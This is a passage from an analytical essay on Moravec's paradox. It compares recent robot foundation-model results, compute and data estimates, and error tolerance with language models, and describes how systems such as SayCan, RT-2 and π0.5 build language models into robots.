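For *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence trained its existing robot foundation model further on each task, in most cases with under nine hours of data. Its robots won gold for going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. They won silver for turning a sock inside out and for picking up an object with a dog-waste bag. On average, they succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. A model trained on images and text but without general robot training completed none of the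 tasks and got 9% of the way.

These results are strong evidence that such chores were not out of reach, but a robot that fails half the time isn't much use. Holson told Scientific American that it might not work with a different table, different lighting and a different sock. He said each step towards generality seems to take ten times as much data. His medals were also an uncertain guide to difficulty. Physical Intelligence thought that making a peanut butter sandwich, a silver-medal task, was harder than using a key, a gold-medal task.

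Four months later Generalist announced GEN-1, a robot foundation model with much higher success rates on simpler, repetitive work. The company gave these figures for three tasks:

| | GEN-1 | GEN-0, its predecessor | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 99% | 50% | 2% |
| Folding boxes | 99% | 81% | 13% |
| Packing phones | 99% | 62% | 42% |
| Average | 99% | 64% | 19% |

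Each result required about an hour of robot data, after extensive pretraining on recordings of people. GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models.

Generalist also published long runs without a failure, including 86 T-shirts folded and 1,800 blocks packed. A robot that folds each shirt correctly 97% of the time would still have a 7% chance of folding 86 in a row, so that run alone doesn't establish a 99% success rate, particularly since the company chose which runs to show. The longer run of blocks is much stronger evidence. At 99% per block, the chance of packing 1,800 without a failure is about one in 70 million, so the true rate must be higher.

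GEN-1 is evidence that a learned policy can be reliable, which many earlier robots were not. It is weaker evidence that skills transfer to new tasks, because Generalist trained it on each of these tasks before testing it. The company acknowledges that some tasks fell short of 99% success and that some uses need a higher rate. At 99%, a machine that folds 1,000 boxes a day leaves about ten for someone to fix.

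Recovering from mistakes seems to have contributed to these numbers. When GEN-1 sorted car parts into kits, a washer sometimes slipped in its grip. The robot would set the washer down and pick it up again, push it partly into its slot to get a better hold, or use its other hand too. Generalist says these responses were well outside the training data. If so, the policy wasn't limited to the situations its teachers had shown it, a limit that makes errors grow with the square of task length.

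### Thirty unfamiliar homes

The largest recent test of transfer came from Figure on 17 September 2026. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that robots running Figure's new model, Helix 2.5, completed 56% of their trials in 30 homes where they had never been, compared with 9% for the same model without pretraining on the company's recordings of human behaviour. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, gives the count behind the 56% as 237 successes in 420 trials. The margin of error on that result is about five percentage points, far too small to explain the gap.

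The robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. The rules were strict, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from Tencent's technology news service. Tidying meant putting away all of 13 to 15 toys, with no partial credit, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. If tidying succeeded at the overall rate of 56% and each toy was an independent step, the formula *pⁿ* implies that the robots handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time.

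Figure had trained the robots on all three chores elsewhere, so the test shows transfer to new homes and objects but not to new tasks. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports others in the industry saying that the model doesn't generalise at all. That is hard to reconcile with the 9% baseline, since both versions had the same task training and faced the same unfamiliar homes. The robots were also still slow. In a demonstration described in 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), folding four towels took more than five minutes. In another, the robot missed a toy on its first attempt and tried again from a different angle.

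Success rates like these depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found in April 2026 that robots failed at about 88% of household tasks. That result and Figure's 56% come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure five months of progress.

Robots do better at work where people can control the surroundings. BMW says that at its South Carolina plant in 2025, Figure's previous humanoid loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. Salvador reports that BMW also had to install extra safety barriers and improve the factory's mobile network. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence showed one of its models driving a wheel loader on a commercial job in Utah, scooping material into a dump truck with nobody in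 the cab. The company still had no revenue later that month, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026).

The company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated chores. A chore finished with that help isn't evidence that NEO can do it alone.

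### Hands, power and cost

Newman's list of obstacles includes both control problems and hardware problems that would remain even with perfect control, such as a weak hand or a flat battery. To control its movements, a robot must pick out an object in a cluttered room, find joint positions that let it grasp the object, and plan again when a child runs into the kitchen. It also needs context, such as where the owner keeps the cleaning supplies. Language models do not help with the hardware problems. Newman credits them with great strides in reasoning, planning and common sense, but adds that the physical world brings further difficulties.

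Hands may be the hardest part to build. A human hand can bend in roughly two dozen independent ways. Some robot hands can bend in 27, but Newman says none comes close to the human combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. A finger has little room for strong motors, so Agility Robotics, which makes a warehouse humanoid, expects future robots to have motors in the forearm that pull the fingers by tendons, much as human muscles do.

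Power limits how long a robot can work. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge, according to Rivière and Denain, while wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground. One humanoid, UBTECH's Walker S2, swaps its own battery to keep working. Wheeled robots can also carry heavy motors and batteries more easily and are less likely to fall, but they can't climb stairs or step over clutter. To stop itself falling, a humanoid has to throw a leg forward very fast, which Holson considers dangerous for anyone nearby, and it falls if it loses power.

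Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that did laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would have a large market at around $20,000. They put the price of Figure's humanoid at $130,000. The Unitree G1 costs $13,500, but one poured water on the leaves and the floor in the plant-watering demonstration they describe. Understanding AI points out that the purchase price is only part of the expense, since a robot must also run for hours without breaking down and be cheap to repair.

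Better control can make up for some missing hardware. For example, Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key without force sensors. But the company didn't attempt Holson's gold-medal laundry task, which was to turn a dress shirt right side out and hang it up, because the robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. Physical Intelligence said it should fix this in the next version of the hardware.

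## Whether the two are equally hard: evolution, computation and data compared

In step 4 of the argument, no_op puts commonsense language in the same class as perception and movement. Whether it belongs there depends on what "hard" means. A skill can be hard because it evolved to a high level in people over a very long time, because a machine needs a great deal of computation or data to learn it, or because users won't put up with mistakes. Language and physical skill compare differently on each of these measures.

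### Evolutionary age and selection

Moravec's explanation of the paradox relied mainly on how old a skill is. Erdil thinks this captures something important but isn't enough. Basic communication is also quite old, he points out, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He therefore proposes that a skill is hard to reproduce if it is old and being better at it gave an animal a large advantage in survival or reproduction. Vision and movement meet both conditions. Communication meets only the first, because an animal that is good at it gains little when the others are bad at it. Abstract reasoning is too new for selection to have improved it much.

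Age matters because natural selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance, which is extremely valuable to bacteria in a laboratory dish, can take hundreds of generations to spread. Erdil also has to assume that there was room for improvement, since extra time adds nothing once evolution has found the best design. He takes the weak performance of AI on some tasks as a sign of this, but not as decisive evidence.

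Evolution could have made people good at movement by storing the skill in their genes, or by giving them brains that learn it well. Erdil uses the size of the genome to argue for the second. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells). At one byte each, recording their strengths would take

10¹⁴ × 1 byte = 100 terabytes.

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, or two bits, so the genome holds at most

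3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes.

Erdil puts the genome at 400 megabytes, but on either figure it is more than 100,000 times too small to specify the whole brain. We also share a significant part of it with plants, which have no brains. He concludes that genes can specify the brain's general layout, its learning method and some basic instincts, and that the rest has to be learned from experience within a lifetime.

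This changes Moravec's account, in which the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience. If people mostly inherit a good way of learning to move, a machine that learns less well might make up for it with more data or computation. But the genome's size limits only how much knowledge an animal can inherit, not how useful that knowledge is. A foal stands and walks within hours of birth, so a few hundred megabytes can evidently encode a good deal of physical skill.

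Erdil applies his two conditions to language and finds it unsurprising that fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots, because language evolved recently. This explanation is reasonable, but he published it in December 2024, after the chatbots had arrived, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

He also proposes judging how strongly evolution has optimised a skill by how little people differ in it. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as somebody else's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. We tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best people are ahead of the average, so a skill that everyone has looks easy. He argues that this is why people wrongly rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than muscle control. The comparison should be between people with the same training time, and he treats it as one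 signal among many.

The signal doesn't clearly support Erdil's ranking for the ability no_op is writing about. Adults differ widely in how well they write novels, but very little in whether they can tell that "it" means the trophy. People average about 95% on Winograd schemas. Physical skill has the same split, since almost everyone can cross a room but very few can do a triple somersault. Understanding ordinary sentences therefore looks more like walking than like mathematics. The evidence is weak, though, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't reveal much variation.

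A more basic problem is that only part of language is new. Grammar and vocabulary may be recent, but understanding the trophy sentence depends on knowledge about the sizes of objects, and animals were judging what would fit through a gap long before language existed. The sentence about the councillors depends on who is afraid of whom, which matters to any animal that lives in a group. Such knowledge is plausibly both old and strongly selected, so by Erdil's own conditions it should be hard, which supports no_op's position. However, a reader needs only a coarse version of it. Knowing that a big enough suitcase will hold any trophy takes much less than being able to look at a particular trophy and suitcase and turn the trophy until it slides in.

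In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan calls the evolutionary explanation "highly dubious" and doubts that reasoning can be separated from older abilities. Moravec described reasoning as a thin veneer that works only because much older sensory and motor knowledge supports it. Narayanan speculates that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without this older knowledge. He also points out that the logic programs Moravec admired failed outside closed worlds, and that reasoning there requires common sense, which the paradox's own supporters class as hard.

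Language models don't fit either man's view well, because they apply common sense without ever having moved a body. But they learned from text by people who do have bodies, and that text may contain enough of the older knowledge to build on. Evolutionary age gives a fairly good reason to think grammar is easier than movement, but hardly any reason to think common sense is. It also reflects how good people are at a skill, which a machine may not need to match, since a laundry robot could be useful while remaining far worse with its hands than a person.

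### Computation

Erdil gets his range of 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations for a brain's first 30 years by assuming that its 10¹⁴ synapses each fire between 1 and 100 times a second on average. He counts each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has estimated the training compute of many language and robot models. Its robot figures cover models that handle objects in the real world.

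| | Released | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| **Language** | | |
| RoBERTa Large | July 2019 | 8.5 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| **Robots** | | |
| Helix (Figure) | February 2025 | 8.8 × 10²² |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10²² |
| GR00T-N1.5 (NVIDIA) | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ |

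The computation used to train GPT-3 falls within Erdil's range for a human brain, while Grok 4 used 50 to 5,000 times as much as the brain. The robot model π0.5 falls just below the range, with about a fifth of GPT-3's computation and about 0.01% of Grok 4's. The brain estimate doesn't show whether language or movement takes more computation, because it covers everything a person learns in 30 years and doesn't separate the two.

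These figures support part of step 4. The theorem prover EQP needed about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions for its five-week proof. Training RoBERTa, one of the first networks to come close to human performance on Winograd schemas, took more than 50 million times as many operations. Counting one instruction as one operation, that training would have taken about 270 million years on a 1-MIPS computer like those Moravec's contemporaries used. Developers train the network only once, and running it on a sentence afterwards takes a tiny fraction of that computation. Still, with the only method that has worked so far, commonsense language requires far more computation than classical formal reasoning.

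Language and physical skill don't necessarily need equal amounts of training compute. π0.5 had seven times the training compute of RoBERTa, but this doesn't show that robots need more, because the two models do different things at different levels of competence. Winograd schemas are a narrow test, and Figure's robots were still failing 44% of their trials in unfamiliar homes in September 2026. A fair comparison would need a robot that handles objects as reliably as the best language models handle sentences. Nobody has built one, so the compute needed to train it is unknown.

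Epoch AI found that the largest models for handling objects typically use about 1% of the compute of frontier models in other fields. It fitted a trend line to each group and compared them on 6 August 2025, when the frontier line stood at about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the robot line at 2.3 × 10²⁴. The robot line is based on only 14 models, and its 90% confidence band allows a share from about 0.3% to 5%, even if the frontier line is exactly right.

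The 1% figure partly overstates the computation devoted to robotics, because many robot models start from a network that another team has already trained on text and images. Epoch AI counts all of that earlier training if the network's parameters affect the robot's actions. Training on robot data alone took much less computation. In the subset of ten models that Epoch AI checked, the largest amount of robot-specific training, for GR00T-N1.5, took about 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 0.05% of the frontier level. The 1% figure also leaves out computation spent on simulations and on generating training data, which makes it too low. NVIDIA used its Cosmos models to produce some of the data for an earlier robot model, GR00T-N1. The largest Cosmos model took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 20 times as much as GR00T-N1 itself.

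Epoch AI infers that compute isn't what holds robots back. Many of the strongest robot models come from laboratories that also train much larger models and could have used more compute for robots if they had known how to use it well. Scarce data and limited hardware are likelier obstacles. The inference is convincing for Google and NVIDIA, but less so for start-ups such as Physical Intelligence and Figure, which have no frontier language model to divert compute from. Epoch AI also had to leave out many models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate their compute even to within a factor of about 30.

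Some of this has probably changed since. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a robot model that had been training continuously for more than eight months by August 2026. The announcement doesn't give the total training compute in FLOP, but the company kept the training going because every measure it tracked was still improving. This is evidence against the idea that robot developers can't use more compute.

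Generalist had earlier claimed to see Moravec's paradox in its own training runs. In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, networks with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) stopped improving during training, while networks with six or seven billion kept improving. Researchers had seen language models stall in a similar way, but at around ten million parameters. Generalist concludes that perception and dexterity demand far more computation than abstract reasoning. But the size at which a network stalls also depends on how much data it gets and how varied the data are. The two experiments used different data and different measures of error, so the hundredfold difference in size can't be attributed to the difficulty of the skill alone.

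Physical skill clearly demands more speed from a model than commonsense language does. A language model can spend a minute on a difficult question, while GEN-1.5 outputs movements at 100 steps a second.

### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate of around 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for all the good text available to developers. The biggest language models learn from tens of trillions. Robot developers have no such stock and must record their own data. With teleoperation, each hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and a robot's. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate handling hard to record, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are good enough for training.

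The best-known estimate of the shortage of robot data comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) wrote that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset reported at that time contained about one year of data and had taken slightly less than a year to collect. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on a comparable amount of data would be available in 100,000 years. Goldberg doesn't believe it will take that long. He expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually and uses the number to argue for faster ways of gathering data.

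The estimate depends on three assumptions: that an hour of robot movement is worth an hour of reading, that data collection won't speed up, and that only video paired with a robot's own motor commands counts.

Data collection soon sped up. Less than three months after Goldberg's article, Generalist announced that it had trained GEN-0 on 270,000 hours (31 years) of recorded human activity and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, about 59 years of recordings per year, the wait would fall from 100,000 years to roughly 1,700. By April 2026 the company had half a million hours. In July the electronics company Xiaomi (2026) reported a model trained on 100,000 hours of recordings made without a robot, plus more than 7,200 hours with robots in real homes. Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, lists a collection of about a million hours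 of first-person video.

Most of these hours wouldn't count under Goldberg's strict definition. When Generalist announced GEN-1, it said that the base models of GEN-0 and GEN-1 had been trained on data from cheap devices worn by people, with no robot data. Yet GEN-1 achieved its best results with only an hour of robot data per task, and GEN-1.5 needed less. After a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training, GEN-1.5 succeeded in an average of 59% of attempts across ten tasks, such as working a zip or opening a jar. With five minutes of data per task and ten small training updates, it reached 83%. The tasks were short and simple, and Generalist chose them. Even so, the results are strong evidence that recordings of people can replace most of the robot data that Goldberg thought necessary.

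The newsletter It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* answers Goldberg with a calculation of its own. Its target is 2 trillion tokens, the amount used for the language model Llama 2. A robot that records ten useful tokens a second, day and night, would take about 6,300 years to collect them. Much of what a robot records is repetitive, so the newsletter raises this to 70,000 years. It then assumes a fleet of 1,000 robots, and that each year of robot data can be stretched with ten years of simulation and ten of human video:

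70,000 ÷ (1,000 × 10 × 10) = 0.7 years.

The fleet would cost about a billion dollars. The author calls these numbers made up, and small changes to them have large effects. If the benefits of simulation and video don't combine, so that only one tenfold reduction applies, collecting the data would take 7 years. If neither helps, it would take 70. Matching the tens of trillions of tokens that language models now use would multiply these times by at least ten. The calculation still shows that Goldberg's huge number comes mostly from assuming one small data-collection effort that never grows.

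### LeCun's four-year-old

Whether an hour of movement is worth an hour of reading is a harder question. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning whose company AMI Labs works on models of the physical world, compares text with vision in bytes instead of hours. LeCun (2026) gives the training text of a typical large language model as 3 × 10¹³ tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, and the 2 million fibres of the optic nerves carry about one byte a second each:

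16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

A four-year-old has therefore taken in slightly more data than the language model, though a person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to read the model's text. LeCun concludes that human-level AI requires data from the real world, not just text.

His method can also be applied to robot recordings. If GEN-1's half a million hours carry as many bytes per second as a child's optic nerves, they compare with text like this:

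| | Hours | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Text for a large language model | 1.3 billion (reading time) | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| A child's vision to age four | 16,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| GEN-1's recordings | 500,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ |

Robots have about 2,600 times less data than language models when measured in hours, but 40 times more when measured in bytes. The byte estimate is plausible, since Generalist mentions handling dozens of petabytes (10¹⁵ bytes each) for GEN-0. So a claim that robots are short of data means little without a unit, and neither hours nor bytes measure how much a machine can learn from the data.

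Counting bytes almost certainly overstates how much useful information vision provides. One moment of a video looks much like the next, while a sentence rarely repeats the one before. Much of the rest of the video is detail that a model can't predict. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* explains that a system trained to predict the next frame pixel by pixel produces a blurry average. LeCun proposes having the model predict an abstract summary of the scene and ignore the detail. If that is necessary, much of the 10¹⁴ bytes was not useful.

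A comment in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that any such comparison of children with language models should also include blind and deafblind people, who acquire common sense from far less sensory data. This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence depends on an enormous flow of images. It is weaker support for the idea that text is enough, because blind people still touch and move things all day. The same comment points out that frontier models also learn from images, which LeCun's total for them leaves out.

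Relative to a child's experience, GPT-3 had far more training data than GEN-1. Frank (2023) estimates that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words, while GPT-3's training data came to 500 billion tokens, some 8,000 times as many. At LeCun's rate, a five-year-old has been awake for about 20,000 hours, and GEN-1's half a million hours are 25 times that. If robots needed the same ratio as GPT-3, they would need around 170 million hours, more than 300 times GEN-1's total. Nothing shows that the two ratios should match, but the comparison makes it unsurprising that robot models are still clumsier than children.

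### Video and simulation

Goldberg doubts that existing video will close the gap soon. He estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, including plenty of people cooking and folding laundry. But he argues that a flat image doesn't give the exact movements of fingers and objects in three dimensions, and he doesn't expect computer vision to recover them accurately in the foreseeable future.

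Developers have partly avoided that problem by making their own videos. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) trained a model on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video labelled with the actions being performed, and reports that skill transfers better from human hands to robot hands as the amount of video grows. Similarly, in Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes, its model did far better with pretraining on recordings of people than without it. However, somebody has to pay for each hour of these purpose-made recordings, and these results don't show that the 35,000 years of video on YouTube are usable.

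Simulation could in principle supply unlimited practice, and it already does for walking. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* describes how Figure had a virtual copy of its robot try to walk millions of times, producing a controller that worked on the real robot. Goldberg accepts this but calls simulation "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects. Grippers and objects bend slightly as they touch, and friction depends on microscopic differences in their surfaces. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

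That judgement may be getting out of date. NVIDIA, which sells simulation software, says simulation now helps researchers teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small components (Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*). Engineers at Generalist recorded a demonstration in a simulator and put it into GEN-1.5's short-term memory. A real robot then performed the task, although the model had never trained on simulated data. This worked for some tasks. Both companies have products to promote, and neither result shows that simulated practice can replace most real recordings.

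Developers disagree about how serious the data shortage still is. Generalist said in November 2025 that data no longer limited robotics, while Xiaomi wrote in July 2026 that scarce data had been the main limit on how far robot models could grow. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a formal debate in May 2025 over whether data will solve robotics, with some roboticists favouring explicit models of physics.

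Physical skill has so far been harder than language in terms of data, partly because people wrote down trillions of words for their own purposes but had no reason to record their hand movements. This shortage of movement data is weak evidence of how much data either skill inherently requires.

### Tolerance of error

A user who gets a poor sentence from a chatbot can ask for another, but a robot that drops a glass can't undo the damage. Heavybit's *Why Robots Are Hard with Ren Wang*, an investor's podcast, makes the same point with a dish that slips and breaks during washing. A machine that acts on the physical world has much less room for error, so developers need to be far surer that it works before they release it.

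Suppose a chatbot and a dishwashing robot are both right 97% of the time. Most people would find the chatbot useful. If the robot washed 30 dishes a day and each failure broke one, it would break about one dish a day. During training, too, a language model can produce a million bad answers without damaging anything, but a robot that learns by trial and error outside simulation wears out its parts and breaks what it handles.

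Some physical work tolerates more mistakes. The package-sorting machines made by Ambi Robotics, a company that Goldberg co-founded, drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps out. Goldberg says they have sorted over 100 million packages while collecting 22 years of data. If those 22 years are running time, each machine handles about 500 packages an hour, so it succeeds more than 99% of the time. That is good enough because a dropped package usually survives, and a badly folded towel does even less harm.

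Some mistakes in language tasks can't be undone either, such as a wrong dose in a medical answer once a patient has swallowed it, or an AI agent's deletion of files. These tasks become more like physical work as people let language models act without checking them. In most everyday uses of chatbots, though, a person still reads the answer before acting on it. That check accounts for part of language models' commercial lead over robots, and that part would exist even if the two skills were equally hard to learn.

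## Whether success with language makes success with robots more likely

Step 5 of no_op's argument, from language to robots, requires only that progress on both depended on the same thing, and that it is now available, even if one problem is harder than the other. No_op thinks progress depended on computing power. Language models might also help robots in a way no_op doesn't mention, because developers can build one into a robot and use its common sense directly. Each possibility needs its own evidence, because either could be true without the other.

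### Computing power as the shared obstacle

Cheap parallel chips may have brought both language and physical skill within reach of machines, which is one reason to expect that the two shared an obstacle. A commenter in wallflower's thread suggested that perception applies fairly simple operations to very large amounts of data, which is easy with many processors working in parallel, while logical reasoning is mostly serial. Training a language model is also highly parallel. The ordinary processors used for decades beforehand were better suited to formal reasoning.

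Image recognition is the best precedent. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network, which searches for the same small patterns in every part of an image, to read handwritten digits. For the next two decades such networks had little success with ordinary photographs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a much larger one for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. In the ImageNet contest, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories and get five guesses at each, it was wrong 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The team added some newer techniques, but the central idea was more than twenty years old. If a lack of hardware could hold back one kind of perception for that long, it might have been holding back robots too.

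But the Toronto network also depended on new data as well as new hardware. It learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, a collection that hadn't existed a few years earlier. The collection could be assembled because people had already put the pictures on the internet for their own reasons, much as they had with text. More data therefore explains the network's success about as well as more computing power does. The precedent also shows how slowly one success can lead to another. Recognising objects is on the hard side of Moravec's paradox, as movement is, so someone in 2012 who reasoned like no_op would have expected capable robots soon, but robots were still clumsy more than a decade later.

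Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, combined results from many research papers and found that robot models improve with more data, larger networks and more computation. That finding doesn't show which of the three is scarcest. Epoch AI thinks data and hardware are likelier obstacles than compute, which would make no_op right that enough computing power exists. Epoch AI adds that the large amount of unused computing power could bring faster gains if those obstacles ease.

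### The replies on Hacker News

The first user to reply to no_op, lsy, compared the argument to saying that because the first 90% of a project took an enormous amount of time, the last 10% must be well within reach. Experience with projects suggests the opposite, and Bar-Hillel had given translators the same warning with his "80% fallacy". But the comparison only works if language and robotics are parts of one job and the easier part came first, whereas no_op was treating them as separate problems with a common constraint. Another user, nopinsight, objected that it is far from obvious that the world of thought is much less complex than the physical world, though none of the three offered a measurement.

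A user called lairv made a more damaging point, though in reply to the essay under discussion and not to no_op. Language models could learn from text that already existed, but there is no similar record of movement. People write about everything, while contractors and researchers record robots doing a narrow range of tasks in a few places. lairv doubted that even the largest public collection contained a single example of a robot picking up a rock and throwing it into a lake. Robot data also has no common form. Any language model can learn from any text, but recordings from one robot may transfer poorly to another with a slightly different design.

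Even so, lairv concluded only that robot data is much harder to collect, and was not convinced that robotics is inherently harder than generating text or images. Companies can reduce a shortage of data by paying for more recordings.

PeterStuer, who worked on autonomous robots in the 1980s and 1990s, explained why computing power alone doesn't make up for missing experience. A faster computer speeds up digital practice, but running a robot through 10,000 practice grasps at ten times the normal speed would change the physics of grasping. Digital practice can be done in parallel by adding processor cores, while physical practice needs more robots, which are expensive and wear out. He thought virtual environments might be a partial solution.

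### Whether computation can replace recordings

In a simulator, more computing power does mean more practice. Another commenter described a common method in which someone steers a simulated robot through a task, and the software then varies friction, textures and other conditions while a policy practises faster than real time. If the real conditions fall within the range of variation, the policy may work on a real robot. So far this works better for walking than for handling objects.

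A newer substitute is video generated by a world model, a network that predicts what a camera will see next. Peike Li's *Robotics has a scaling law* describes DreamGen, a 2025 project that began with teleoperation of a humanoid robot on a single pick-and-place task. A video model generated new scenes with different objects, layouts and rooms, which expanded the original data more than 300-fold. After training on these scenes, the robot learned 22 behaviours that nobody had demonstrated to it.

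Li reports that the robot's success rate rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of generated examples. This means that each tenfold increase adds about the same number of percentage points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenfold increase adds 15 points. Going from 40% to 85% then takes three such increases, or

10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as many examples.

This takes a lot of computation rather than people's time. It is the best evidence that computing power can make up for missing recordings, at least for the kinds of movement the video model already generates well.

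Touch is the weak point of learning from video. A video model can convincingly show a hand gripping a mug when the real mug would slip. Li describes another system, LAPA, that learned from video without any robot commands and still beat a leading model trained on real robot actions. It was better at following language and handling unfamiliar objects, but it failed more often at grasping. V-JEPA 2, released by Meta in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of web video and only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then pick up and put down unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time. That is impressive for so little robot data, but folding a shirt is much harder than picking things up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that some video models are beginning to learn how the physical world works, but that the move into physical spaces is at an early stage.

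### How developers put a language model into a robot

An early approach let the language model choose what to do and left the movement to other software. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave Google's language model PaLM a menu of short skills, such as "pick up the sponge", that they had trained separately. Their system, SayCan, gives every skill a score:

score = P(the skill is a useful next step) × P(the robot will succeed at it now).

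The language model supplies the first probability from the instruction, and another network estimates the second from the camera image. Suppose someone has spilled a drink, and PaLM gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If no sponge is in view, their chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying these gives scores of 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. (These numbers are invented.) The system adds the chosen step to the text and repeats the calculation until it selects "done".

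PaLM's common sense helped the robot interpret requests. When a person asked for a drink and a snack after a workout, it brought water and an apple. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan with PaLM chose a correct plan 84% of the time and carried out the whole task 74% of the time. With FLAN, a weaker language model, those rates fell to 70% and 61%. Ahn and colleagues presented this as the first sign that improving the language model brings a similar improvement in the robot.

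The robot completed 88% of the correct plans with PaLM (74% ÷ 84%) and 87% with FLAN (61% ÷ 70%). The better language model improved the plans but made almost no difference to how well the robot carried them out. Good plans were of little use when the movements were difficult. SayCan planned all 21 requests involving a drawer correctly but completed only 33% of them, because the robot failed at the chain of movements.

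A vision-language-action model does without the fixed menu of skills. Developers start from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, and train it to output movements too. In RT-2, a well-known example from Google DeepMind, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, wrote each movement as eight whole numbers. Three give the change in the hand's position, three give its rotation, one sets the gripper and one signals that the task is over. The software divides the range of each movement into 256 steps. If one command could move the hand up to 10 centimetres either way (an invented range), each step would be

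20 cm ÷ 256 ≈ 0.8 mm.

The network predicts these numbers the same way it predicts words. During training, Brohan and colleagues mixed the original images and text from the web with recordings from 13 robots in an office kitchen. Including the web data helped the network keep what it had already learned.

In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did about as well on familiar tasks as RT-1, a much smaller predecessor that used the same robot recordings. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, it succeeded about twice as often as RT-1. The best version did more than three times as well as RT-1 on instructions that required knowledge missing from the robot recordings, such as moving a can to the person with glasses. When told to pick up the bag that was about to fall off the table, RT-2 chose the right one. The web data didn't teach RT-2 any new movements, but it did let RT-2 apply the skills in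 the robot recordings to more situations.

This fits a distinction Lambert (2023) drew two months later in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?* He expected language models to help choose what a robot tries, but not to control its motors.

Physical Intelligence mixed data much more extensively to train π0.5 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025). Only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training came from mobile robots doing household tasks. The rest came from other kinds of robot, laboratory tasks, and images and text from the web, among other sources. When told to put away the dishes, the model first predicts a smaller task in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movement, based on those words and the camera images. SayCan divided the work similarly, but π0.5 does both parts with one network. After training that included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots, it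 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, in sequences lasting 10 to 15 minutes. This weakens lairv's worry that data from one robot is of little use to another. The result doesn't show how much language contributed, because the other 97.6% of the examples included data both from other robots and from the web.

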